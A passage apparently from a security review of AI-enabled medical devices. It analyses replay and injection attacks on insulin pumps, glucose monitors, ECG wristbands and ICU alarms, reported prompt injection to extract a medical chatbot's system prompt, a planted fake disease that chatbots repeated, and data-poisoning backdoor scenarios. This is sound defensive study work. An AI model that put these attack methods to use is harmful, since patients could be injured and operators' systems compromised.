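With $d = 0.1$, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, and a detector that flagged 5% of normal windows would catch at most 15% of replayed ones.

A real replay usually leaves some difference, such as a jump where the recording meets the live signal. But a ten-minute recording contains 60 ten-second windows, and at most two of them would include a join.

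A receiver that stored more of the past signal could catch some replays by looking for exact repeats. Electrical noise makes every stretch of a heart signal slightly different, so ten seconds that exactly match an earlier ten seconds are almost certainly a copy. The attacker could evade this check by adding a little noise or by using a recording the receiver has never stored.

### Counters, timestamps and one-time challenges

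The receiver can tell that data are fresh only if they include something that an old recording could not contain. A sensor can return a nonce (the one-time number described earlier), number its messages, or add the time to each one.

| Method | What the receiver accepts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Only a higher number than the last one | An attacker blocks a message and delivers it late, before any newer one arrives |
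| Timestamp | Only messages from, say, the last ten seconds | A replay within ten seconds works, and a wrong clock makes the receiver reject genuine data |
| One-time challenge | Only a reply that contains the latest random number | The sensor must be able to receive as well as send, which uses more battery |
| Signature alone | Any message that the sensor really produced | Every complete recording passes |

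A signature does not prevent replay by itself, because a recorded message includes its valid signature. But the other methods need one, since an attacker could otherwise give an old reading a new number. The sensor therefore computes a tag from everything that must not change:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{patient},\, n,\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the reading and $n$ is the counter, timestamp or challenge. MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of signature that the receiver checks with the secret key $k$ it shares with the sender. Including the patient's identity stops an attacker from passing off one patient's reading as another's.

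*Hijacking an insulin pump* (Li, Raghunathan and Jha, 2011) describes laboratory attacks on a popular glucose-monitoring and insulin system. *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking* (Venere) reports that researchers at Purdue and Princeton proposed protecting insulin pumps with a technique long used in car keys, which send a different code with every press. A poster from the same group, *Enhancing the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical Devices* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), lists sending outdated data or commands and sending invented glucose values as separate attacks. A freshness check with a secure tag would stop both.

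### Radcliffe's glucose monitor

In August 2011, the security researcher Jay Radcliffe gave a talk about the insulin pump and continuous glucose monitor he wore for his diabetes. The Black Hat abstract, *Hacking Medical Devices for Fun and Insulin* (2011), describes both devices as using proprietary wireless communication. According to Medical Xpress (2011), Radcliffe found that he could intercept the sensor's signals and broadcast old ones more strongly than the live ones, so that the monitor kept displaying the same outdated readings.

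An attacker does not need to understand the data format to carry out a replay attack, because the attack only repeats what the sensor has already sent. Radcliffe tested his own devices, so his demonstration is little evidence of how many other products had the same weakness. He also found a way to send commands to his pump, but an attacker would have had to be within about 200 feet of the patient.

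A person who sees an old reading may notice that it does not fit how they feel, but a system that doses automatically has no such check. Suppose the system aims for a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and the patient is already there. If an attacker replays a reading of 170 from after lunch, the system orders enough insulin to lower the level by 60. If nobody intervened, the patient would fall to about 50, below the level of around 70 at which hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, begins.

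A neural network could make this error as easily as a simple formula. It might detect that glucose readings were not falling after a dose, but a blocked insulin tube would produce the same pattern. If it responded to the persistently high readings with more insulin, it would increase the harm.

### The Animas pump

Five years later, Radcliffe found that the Animas OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump with a wireless remote, had no defence against replay. *R7-2016-07*, a report by his employer, Rapid7, explains that the messages between remote and pump had no sequence numbers or timestamps, so an attacker could record a patient's command for a dose and send it again later. The pump and remote also communicated without encryption, and an attacker could imitate the remote.

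Rapid7 suggests that standard encryption with a unique key pair would mitigate these problems. This would mitigate replay only if the encryption system also checks that each message is new, as many standard ones do. If the pump accepted the same encrypted command twice, an attacker could still repeat a dose by resending the command, even without being able to read it.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2016) gives the flaws a base severity of 9.3 out of 10, and 6.5 after adjusting for how people use the pump. Johnson & Johnson, which owned Animas, told patients that the probability of unauthorised access was "extremely low", according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Warns Diabetic Patients About Hacking Risks of Insulin Pumps* (2016). These judgements are compatible because a severe flaw can still be unlikely to cause harm. Rapid7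 also considered widespread attacks unlikely. The remote normally worked from about 10 metres away. Rapid7 believed that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could reach the pump from one or two kilometres, but did not report testing this.

Johnson & Johnson did not plan to update the pump's software. It advised worried patients to turn off the radio, limit the amount of insulin the pump could deliver, or switch on a vibrating alert that would let them cancel a dose. A maximum for each dose would not block a replayed command, because the original dose was already below it. Two-hour and daily limits would be more useful, since they restrict how often an attacker could repeat the dose.

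Radcliffe thought patients who followed the company's advice would be safe (Fortune, 2016). The FDA said at the time that it knew of no case of hackers using such a flaw to harm a patient (Lincoln Daily News, 2016).

### The MiniMed remote recall

Medtronic's MiniMed pumps had a similar problem. According to Health Canada's *Paradigm Insulin Infusion pumps Remote programmer*, an outside researcher reported in May 2018 that someone near a patient could record the remote's radio signal during a dose and replay it later, making the pump deliver insulin the patient had not requested.

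The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps* attributes the recall to the risk that an unauthorised person could "record and replay" the communication between the remote and the pump. The recall began on 7 August 2018 and covered 31,310 devices in the United States. The FDA put it in class I, its most serious category, which it uses when a device may cause serious injury or death. In Healio's *Medtronic expands recall of insulin pump controllers due to cybersecurity risks* (2021), Medtronic said it had no confirmed reports of anyone manipulating a remote in this way.

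Medtronic had distributed the remotes from August 1999 to July 2018. Its first recall letter explained how patients could disable remote dosing when they were not using it. According to Medtronic's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*, this letter went only to people whose pumps were under warranty, so owners of the oldest pumps were the least likely to receive it. In October 2021, more than three years after the first letter, Medtronic extended the notice to everyone it believed might still be using the pumps with a remote, and told them to stop using the remote.

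The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) covers a different MiniMed recall that is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns the pumps themselves, which a nearby attacker could connect to and reprogram without needing a recording. Medtronic could not update the affected pumps to fix the flaw, so the FDA advised patients to switch to other models.

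A developer who adds a neural network to an existing pump or sensor would inherit these weaknesses. Even if the network were accurate and its weights intact, a replayed command sent directly to the pump would bypass it, and a replayed sensor reading would enter it as input. Reverberi and Oswald, in *Breaking (and Fixing) a Widely Used Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, showed that an attacker might not need an old reading by forging incorrect readings from a Dexcom G4 glucose sensor with cheap radio equipment.

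### Heart recordings played into a wristband

Encrypted radio links cannot prevent a replay that enters through the sensor. In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Patané and colleagues tested such a replay in 2017 on the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognises its owner by their heartbeat. The wearer touches an electrode, and the system compares the resulting ECG with a stored template. Once unlocked, the band can log its owner in to a computer, using a one-time challenge to prove that the band is present.

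The team played recorded ECGs into the band's electrodes from an ordinary music player, which can cost less than $10. The band's challenge did not stop the replay, because it checks only whether the band is there, not whether the heartbeat came from a living person.

The study had 41 participants. The researchers used one group to learn how recordings differ between devices, and attacked 21 people in the other. Using recordings made on a Nymi Band, they unlocked the band for 17 of the 21, or 81%. Because the group was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 92%. Two of the four failures involved people who could not unlock the band with their own heartbeat, so poor enrolment data may explain those two better than resistance to the attack.

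Recordings from other devices were less effective, because electrode position and equipment change the shape of an ECG. The team tried a medical monitor in three positions and a monitor that attaches to a smartphone. At least one of these recordings worked for 9 of the 21 people (43%). Eberz and colleagues then adjusted features such as the height and width of each wave with a simple formula:

$$f_j(x) = a_j x + b_j$$

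where $x$ is the measured value of feature $j$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe how that feature usually differs between the two devices. They built artificial heartbeats from the adjusted features and unlocked the band for 13 of the 21 (62%).

| Source of the recording | Unaltered | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nymi Band | 81% | not needed |
| Medical monitor, both arms | 28% | 50% |
| Medical monitor, right arm and left leg | 6% | 6% |
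| Medical monitor, held in the hands | 0% | 24% |
| Smartphone monitor | 29% | 33% |
| Any device except the Nymi Band | 43% | 62% |

The adjusted signals are forgeries based on a recording, so only the middle column measures replay in the strict sense. The comparison also somewhat favours the forgeries, because the team tried two to four random versions of each and counted a success if the band accepted any of them. This fairly represents an attacker's chances, since the band did not limit attempts, but the adjustment itself may account for only part of the rise from 43% to 62%.

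The team attacked developer versions of the band and had not tested the consumer version, which no longer let applications record raw ECGs. That restriction would make the best recordings harder to obtain. Eberz and colleagues write that forged ECGs are not a concern in medicine. This seems too confident for home monitoring, where a patient or an accomplice might have a reason to submit somebody else's ECG. That kind of replay is much harder in hospital, where a nurse attaches the electrodes.

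Liveness detection, which looks for signs that the signal comes from a human body, could help defend against replay. Eberz and colleagues expect an arms race, as with fingerprint readers, because attackers can learn to imitate each new sign. Recordings are also difficult to keep secret because heartbeats appear in medical records and fitness apps, and a leaked heartbeat, unlike a password, cannot be changed.

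### False readings sent to a glucose app

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose level. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts the Bluetooth connection between a glucose sensor and a phone app and replaces the readings with higher ones. The app might then recommend insulin to a patient whose glucose is normal or low.

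This attack is injection rather than replay because the attacker invents the values. The team used a program to search for readings that would mislead the network, between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. They assumed the attacker could not see the network's design or weights but could read other information on the phone, such as recent meals and insulin doses.

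The experiment used public data from six patients. The share of normal or low readings that the network misclassified as high ranged from 28% to 100%, depending on the patient and the scenario. The share was lowest for one patient's low readings after a meal, while another patient's low readings were all misclassified as high in both scenarios. The attack worked better on fasting patients, whose readings needed a smaller increase to count as high.

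Elnawawy and colleagues assumed, based on known flaws, that an attacker could break the Bluetooth connection. They changed values in a dataset rather than intercepting a working sensor, and used a published network in place of the commercial app's confidential one. The success rates therefore indicate what could happen once the connection is broken, but not how often an attacker could break it.

They also don't show a weakness unique to neural networks. A program that predicted that glucose would stay at its latest value would make the same mistake whenever that value was false. An attacker could probably get some of the same effect by replaying the patient's own readings from after a large meal, which would give less control over the values but wouldn't require a search for suitable ones.

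### IoMT-SecAlarmBench: attacks on intensive-care recordings

The most detailed test of replay detection is *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, August 2026). It inserted attacks into real recordings from intensive care and measured whether software detected them and whether they would have changed an alarm. IoMT is the Internet of Medical Things, or medical devices connected to a network.

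The recordings came from a 2015 public competition on false alarms. Each lasts about five minutes and includes an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged each alarm to be true or false. The researchers used the 627 records that contained both an ECG and a pulse signal, which a sensor measures by shining light through the skin. In these records, 231 alarms were true and 396 were false.

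The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows and chose 1,173 clean ones to attack. In a replay, they replaced part of a window with an earlier segment from the same patient or a segment from another patient. They also added false values, some within a plausible range and some outside it. A rate warp stretched or compressed four seconds of signal by 5% to 35% to make the heart seem slower or faster.

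The benchmark has three levels of attacker. At level C1, the attacker controls only the ECG or only the pulse signal. At C2, they control both but change each separately. At C3, they coordinate the changes, for example by replaying an ECG and a pulse signal from the same moment, so that each heartbeat still has a matching pulse.

The researchers tested six attack detectors, all trained only on normal windows. Five were neural networks. The sixth, Isolation Forest, measures how easily a set of random rules can separate one window from the rest. The researchers also built a simpler check for a mismatch in timing between the heartbeat and the pulse. The table shows AUROC when each attacked window is compared with its own clean version.

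| Attack | Six detectors | Timing check |
|---|---|---|
| C1, all attacks on the pulse | 0.72–0.83 | 0.60 |
| C2, all attacks | 0.78–0.89 | 0.58 |
| C3, all attacks | 0.74–0.85 | 0.54 |
| C1, replay of the pulse only | 0.49–0.55 | 0.56 |
| C3, coordinated replay | 0.50–0.55 | 0.55 |
| C3, coordinated rate warp | 0.49–0.54 | 0.54 |

The detectors found many of the attacks that added false values but did about as well as guessing on replay and on the coordinated rate warp. An average over all attacks would have hidden this failure because replay made up only a small share of the attacked windows.

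The results for coordinated replay are close to the 0.5 that the mathematical argument predicts for identical distributions, but they don't prove that detection is impossible. Replaying only the pulse breaks its connection with the ECG, so the window contains evidence of the attack. The timing check missed it because the replay lasted only two seconds, and heartbeat timing in intensive care varies too much for such a short mismatch to stand out. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore describe the failure as a limitation of current general-purpose detectors. They did not tune these detectors, so better ones may exist.

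### Lost alarms

To find out whether undetected attacks mattered, the researchers wrote a reference monitor with three alarms: no heartbeat for four seconds, a heart rate below 40 beats per minute for five beats, and a rate above 140 for 17 beats. One version uses only the ECG. The other sounds an alarm only if the ECG and the pulse agree, a common way to reduce false alarms. In intensive care, up to 86% of alarms can be false.

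| | ECG alone | ECG and pulse must agree |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms sounded without an attack: no heartbeat | 88% | 65% |
| True alarms sounded without an attack: slow heart | 85% | 56% |
| True alarms sounded without an attack: fast heart | 82% | 20% |
| Alarms lost when the attacker replays the pulse | 0% | 38% |
| Alarms lost when the attacker replays the ECG | 36% | 26% |
| Alarms lost under coordinated replay | 32% | 48% |

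The last three rows cover windows after a true alarm in which the monitor would have sounded without the attack. When the monitor required agreement, replaying the pulse alone silenced 38% of those alarms. Under this rule, any one signal can prevent an alarm, so an attacker needs to control only one. Coordinated replay silenced 48%.

Replaying two seconds of old data can be enough to prevent an alarm, because the alarms depend on an unbroken pattern. If a heart stops for five seconds and the attacker inserts two seconds of normal beats in the middle, neither remaining gap reaches the four seconds needed for an alarm. A longer replay of a calm pulse could almost completely keep the agreement rule from raising an alarm, but it would also give the timing check more evidence of the replay.

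These percentages come from only 47 windows. Treating the windows as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 26% to 53% for pulse replay and 34% to 62% for coordinated replay, so the difference between the two attacks is uncertain. The reference monitor is also a weak substitute for a commercial product, because with the agreement rule it missed 80% of true fast-heart alarms even without an attack. A better monitor might lose fewer alarms, but any monitor that requires both signals to agree would still let an attacker block an alarm by controlling one of them.

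A monitor could instead treat disagreement between the signals as a warning. This would make single-signal replay harder to hide, but a loose finger sensor would cause the same disagreement and bring back many of the false alarms the rule was meant to prevent.

### Telling attacks from emergencies

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a classifier on examples of attacks to sort windows into attacks, sensor faults and genuine heart events. It scored an F1 of 0.97 on attacks, but recognised only 2 of 92 genuine events and classified 71 as attacks. A hospital that dismissed the alarms the classifier labelled as attacks would ignore most of the real emergencies.

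This is partly because the classifier was given very few genuine events compared with attacks. Giving it more windows from the same events raised the F1 for genuine events from 0 to 0.22, which is still far too low for clinical use. The high score on attacks combines all attack types, so it doesn't show that the classifier could recognise replay.

The researchers kept each record entirely within the training, validation or test set, but one patient can have several records and the competition data do not identify patients, so some patients may appear in more than one set. As with the chest X-rays, this overlap would normally make the results look better, so it is unlikely to explain why the detectors failed on replay. All the attacks were simulated and chosen in advance, and a real attacker who could test different recordings against a detector might do better.

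Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that finding coordinated attacks probably requires information from outside the waveform, such as a longer history, proof of which device sent the data, cryptographic authentication or records of network traffic. Network records also need careful testing. In a separate public dataset of attacks on medical monitors, they found that a classifier detected every attack when given the computers' addresses and other identifiers, but only 49% without these identifiers and some related connection data. It had mostly learned which computer the attacker used in that experiment, and a real attacker would use a different one.

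## Evidence from deployed systems, and the estimates that stand in for it

In nearly all the attacks described so far, researchers targeted their own models, chips and devices, or used recorded data. Evidence from systems in daily use is much scarcer and consists mainly of regulators' incident records, a handful of lawsuits and a fake disease that a researcher planted online. Published estimates of the risk to hospitals stand in for the missing evidence, but they depend heavily on laboratory results from outside medicine.

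### Recalls and adverse events

The FDA keeps public databases of recalls, in which manufacturers correct or withdraw a product, and of adverse events, which manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers report. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) searched both databases for devices that use machine learning and found more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries.

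The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, followed by false negatives with 103 and high readings with 73. Another 295 reports named no device problem. None of the recalls or adverse events in the team's tables has an attack on a model as its stated cause. However, the tables describe only six recalls and five adverse events in any detail, so the other reports could still mention an attack.

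Even a detailed report may not reveal an attack. In one 2024 case, a heart monitor's algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. An ordinary error, a backdoor or a replayed signal could cause this. In another case, a software fault made a glucose app sometimes log the same reading twice, which led to a recall of 126,271 units. The company fixed the fault with an update, but a replay attack could leave the same duplicate.

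Mitra and colleagues cite security recalls of insulin pumps like those in the previous section. They note that the automated insulin systems now on the market do not use machine learning, so these recalls are not evidence of attacks on neural networks either.

There is much more evidence of exploitable weaknesses. The team examined 15 AI-enabled devices and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds the model invented readings or images. Most of the weaknesses were in connected equipment. A breast-cancer detector, for instance, takes images from an archive server with a known flaw, and an eye-disease detector uses a camera whose computer runs Windows 7. The team does not report breaking into any of the 15 devices, and for eight of them it had to guess what type of model the manufacturer used.

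Mitra and colleagues also cite a 2023 industry report that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, 160 of them with publicly available exploits. Such counts help a hospital decide what to repair, but they do not measure how often anyone has used these flaws to attack a model.

The team also had a language model write a nine-step attack on d-Nav, a program that recommends insulin doses. In it, the attacker breaks into the patient's Wi-Fi router, replaces the glucose readings and causes an overdose. Each step may be possible, but nobody tested whether the whole sequence works.

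### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a service that answers clinicians' questions using medical research, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in a Massachusetts federal court. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that a Pathway co-founder had opened an account with another clinician's professional identifier and made dozens of prompt injection attempts. He allegedly added requests for the system's instructions to ordinary medical questions.

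The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator writes to control how the model answers. The software combines it with each user's question into a single input, so a user can try to make the model repeat the hidden instructions. OpenEvidence did not claim to know whether this had worked, and wrote that the full scope of what Pathway obtained "remains unclear".

Pathway replied that it had obtained nothing, that the system prompt was still confidential and that it had only been comparing competing products, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary, *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*. It also called the complaint an attempt to thwart competition based solely on speculation, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*.

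OpenEvidence sued Doximity, a telehealth company, in June 2025. Its central allegation, reported in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, is that Doximity engineers posed as doctors and used prompt injection to obtain proprietary code. Doximity responded that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

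The two disputes then merged because Doximity bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By early February 2026, it had also dropped its trade-secret claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a judge let OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims, including false advertising and defamation. A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

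On 15 October 2026, the companies told the court they had agreed a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). If they complete it, the court will probably never decide whether any extraction took place.

### Copying instructions and copying a model

The Pathway complaint is about extracting instructions, which is much easier than extracting a model. A system prompt is text, so a single answer could reveal all of it. A language model can invent plausible instructions, so the attacker would still need to check the answer, but could do this by asking in several ways and comparing the results. Copying a model's behaviour takes far more answers. The gallbladder attack used 5,000 queries and ADA-STEAL used 1,500, so a few dozen would be far too few to train a useful copy of a medical language model.

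The stolen material is also worth less on its own. OpenEvidence described the system prompt as representing the model's "underlying algorithms", but the prompt does not contain the model's weights. Bloomberg Law describes system prompts as a way to customise open-source models for a particular purpose, so a competitor could use the same prompt with another model and perhaps get answers in a similar style. The competitor would still lack OpenEvidence's stream of new research and its agreements with journals.

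The complaint mentions model extraction only as background, citing OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If the suspicion is correct, DeepSeek trained its model the same way as the thief models described earlier. OpenEvidence did not accuse Pathway of this in the passages about the system prompt.

Under the classification used here, extracting a system prompt is a passive attack because it leaves the service unchanged for everyone else. It still requires interacting with the service, which gives the owner a chance to detect it. OpenEvidence quoted the alleged requests word for word in its complaint. Its log was a less reliable record of who sent them, since the account allegedly used another clinician's identity.

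### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested deployed chatbots by planting false medical information online. She invented a condition called bixonimania, which some reports describe as an eye disease and others as a skin condition. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two fake studies about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The studies were preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and are no longer available.

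ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were among the chatbots that presented the fabricated disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). That summary is marked as AI-generated, so it is not the strongest source, but the researcher has also described the project in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She got the idea from her lectures, in which she showed students where language models get their data.

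The chatbots could have learned about the disease during training or found it through a web search. As with poisoned retrieval, a falsehood found through search is much easier to remove than one stored in the weights.

The timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from search. Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it* quotes a report in Nature that chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks of the upload. Developers usually need longer than that to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. Training is also less likely because the Gothenburg team published only four documents, while Souly and colleagues could not plant their gibberish backdoor with 100. This comparison is rough because a false fact isn't a backdoor and other websites may have copied the text.

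None of this rules out training as the source, especially for later answers. An invented disease is unusually easy to teach a model because no true articles contradict it. In the earlier formula for competing claims, $F/(F+T)$, the number of true passages $T$ is zero, just as it is for a made-up trigger word. A researcher could distinguish the two routes by asking the same model about the disease with web search on and off. If it described the disease only with search on, training would be an unlikely explanation.

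The experiment is still the closest of these cases to a demonstrated attack on deployed systems, because the team changed the information available to working chatbots and the chatbots repeated it. However, it was a research test, and the chatbots were general products rather than medical devices. It also doesn't show that four documents could change a chatbot's answer about an established drug, for which thousands of correct articles exist.

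### Eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals

Field evidence is so limited that some researchers estimate the danger from laboratory results and knowledge of how hospitals work. The most detailed example is the threat analysis in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026). It draws on 41 studies and describes eight hypothetical attacks, including poisoned X-rays, a manipulated scheduling system and a backdoor in a model sold to many hospitals.

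The abstract gives three main estimates: 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time, and detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. Abtahi states that the scenarios are not documented incidents and rates the confidence in each. Five have medium confidence, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and three have low confidence. None has high confidence, which would require direct support from relevant healthcare experiments.

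The success estimates come from a table that pairs each type of model with a hospital use. The last column of the table below shows the conditions Abtahi gives for the underlying studies.

| Hospital use and type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | What the studies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes and diagnosis, language model | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Decision support, language model | 100–250 | 60–75% | Artificial user feedback |
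| Radiology and pathology, convolutional network | 100–500 | 70–95% | Everyday photographs and some medical images |
| Medical imaging, vision transformer | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| AI shared by several institutions, language model | 250 | at least 60% | Simulated federated training |
| Scheduling, reinforcement learning | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

Only one row mentions medical data. The hospital uses in the other rows are examples of where a similar model might work, not what the researchers attacked. This is a reasonable way to look for risks, but it makes the estimates seem more specific to hospitals than they are.

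Some of the citations also fit their rows poorly. The row on vision transformers cites a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that type of network. The first row covers models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, the same range as Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it cites a different paper and gives a dataset of 1 million to 100 million tokens, whereas their models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion. The row on shared AI cites the same paper as the first row, whose title mentions only instruction tuning. The ranges may still be about right, but a reader can't easily trace them to a particular experiment.

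### Would 250 images be enough?

Applying the laboratory results to hospitals relies most on the claim that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found strong evidence for this in language models with a text trigger. Abtahi extends it to a pneumonia detector trained on a million images, of which an insider has poisoned about 250, or 0.025%. The smallest share that worked in the medical image experiments described earlier was 1%, 40 times larger. Those experiments did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, so they neither support nor refute Abtahi's extension.

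Abtahi explains the claim by how often training uses each sample. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned images, going through it three to five times uses poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean images there are. The argument works well for a trigger that never appears in clean data. But in the pneumonia scenario, the attacker wants the network to miss the disease in a particular group of patients, and the clean data contain many correctly labelled X-rays from that group.

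Suppose the attacker's 250 images show pneumonia in the chosen group but have the label "clear", and the dataset has $T$ correctly labelled pneumonia X-rays from the same group. If the network can't distinguish the two sets, it gives them all the same pneumonia probability, as in the earlier example of false labels without a trigger:

$$p = \frac{T}{T+250}$$

| Correctly labelled pneumonia X-rays from the group | Network's probability of pneumonia |
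|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 95% |

If the group made up a tenth of the million images and 5% of its X-rays showed pneumonia, there would be 5,000 correctly labeled examples. The network would still give these patients a 95% probability of pneumonia, above a threshold of 50%. The attacker would need more than 5,000 false labels to make the network miss them, about 20 times as many as the scenario assumes.

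The attacker could choose a much smaller group, but would then affect fewer patients. With 250 false labels, the network would miss pneumonia only in groups with fewer than 250 correct examples in the whole dataset. This calculation is simplified. An attacker who optimised the images might do better, and even a small drop in probability could push some borderline cases below the threshold. But the scenario as described does not follow from the experiments on triggers.

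An artificial trigger would avoid this problem, but someone would have to add it to the X-ray of every patient they wanted the network to miss. Abtahi assumes that the attacker can only change data they are authorised to handle and cannot modify the system after deployment. A technician might still be able to place a small object beside a patient during the scan. That would be a more targeted attack, and it would need the technician's continued involvement.

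The same difficulty affects the most unusual scenario, in which 200 to 500 people make hospital appointments and recite invented symptoms. An AI scribe, software that writes up the conversation, would record their stories as genuine, and the hospital would later train other models on the records. Abtahi estimates that recruiting the fake patients would cost $20,000 to $200,000. Real patients also use the suggested trigger phrases, such as a remark that the symptoms began after a change of diet, so a large health system's records would probably contain many genuine examples alongside the false ones.

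The scenarios involving a supplier are more convincing. A dishonest employee at a company that trains a shared model could choose an artificial trigger and label the data freely, as the researchers did in most of the backdoor experiments. The attacker would still need to get the trigger into a patient's scan, and the backdoor would have to survive any further training by the hospital, but one successful attack could affect many institutions.

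### How long detection would take

The detection times have less support than the success rates. Abtahi explains that they come from expert judgement, but a later summary lists them among the empirical findings. They also vary within the analysis, which gives 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the main text, and often more than 12 to 24 months in the conclusions. For organ allocation, the estimate is three to five years, because it takes that long to see whether patients' survival differs from what doctors expected.

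How quickly a hospital notices an attack depends mainly on how often it compares the network's answers with patients' final diagnoses. Suppose poisoning reduces a network's sensitivity for one group from 92% to 50%. If the hospital checked ten confirmed cases from that group, it would have about an 83% chance of finding four or more misses, compared with about 0.6% for an unpoisoned network. A hospital that checked ten such cases a week could notice within a week or two, while one that made no comparisons might never notice. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is therefore hard to apply without knowing how a hospital monitors its network.

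Abtahi proposes running several different models on each case and checking whether their disagreements suddenly concentrate in one group of patients. This might detect a poisoned model if the others did not share its data or supplier. But even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, according to the analysis. If the models disagreed as often, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would have to review 1,500 to 2,500 disagreements. Nobody has tested how many attacks the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

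Privacy law can make monitoring harder because finding a pattern may require comparing records from many patients or hospitals. Abtahi argues that many institutions avoid such comparisons for fear of breaking the rules, but acknowledges that both the US health privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow them under certain conditions, so the obstacle is largely practical.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence of safety

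An attack on a medical model would appear in the FDA's records only if somebody noticed a wrong answer, suspected the model, found evidence of tampering and reported it. Each step could fail. Staff might blame a false negative on a difficult scan, and a manufacturer might retrain the model without finding out why it had failed.

The value of missing reports depends on how likely an attack is to produce one. If $a$ is the probability that an attack has happened and $r$ is the probability that it would lead to a public report, then after finding no report the probability becomes

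$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{no report}) = \frac{a(1-r)}{1-ar}$$

Suppose $a$ is 10%. If nine out of ten attacks led to a report, finding no reports would reduce the probability to 1.1%. If one in 20 did, it would fall only to 9.5%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured $r$ for medical AI. The second case is probably closer to the truth because there is so little monitoring.

Model extraction is even less likely to appear in adverse-event records. It does not change any patient's diagnosis, so a hospital would have nothing to report. Court filings and the model owner's query logs are better places to look, although a company may settle quietly or not disclose the theft.

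The lack of evidence limits alarming claims as much as reassuring ones. Abtahi concludes that data poisoning in clinical AI is only a matter of time. That may be right, but eight hypothetical scenarios can't establish it. They help identify which data and suppliers deserve attention, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often attacks happen.

### What regulators require of manufacturers

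Mitra and colleagues report that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion, data leakage and performance drift caused by an attacker, as well as the data poisoning and model theft mentioned earlier.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, unlike this guidance, binds manufacturers. Since 2023, it has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, and a list of the device's software components. The list helps a manufacturer find a vulnerable program, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights.

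It is difficult to tell from public documents how thoroughly manufacturers assess these risks. Mitra and colleagues examined the FDA's published device summaries. For more than 65% of AI-enabled devices, they found either no information about a security assessment or a method they considered inadequate. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more detail in confidence. No summary mentioned security before 2014, but recent ones do so more often.

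Abtahi argues that the FDA's approach to AI in late 2025 focused on drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change) and gave too little attention to deliberate attacks. Monitoring for drift could reveal crude poisoning that lowers accuracy for everyone, but it would probably miss a backdoor. Abtahi recommends that regulators require manufacturers to test resistance to poisoning before sale and set up a way to report suspected manipulation.

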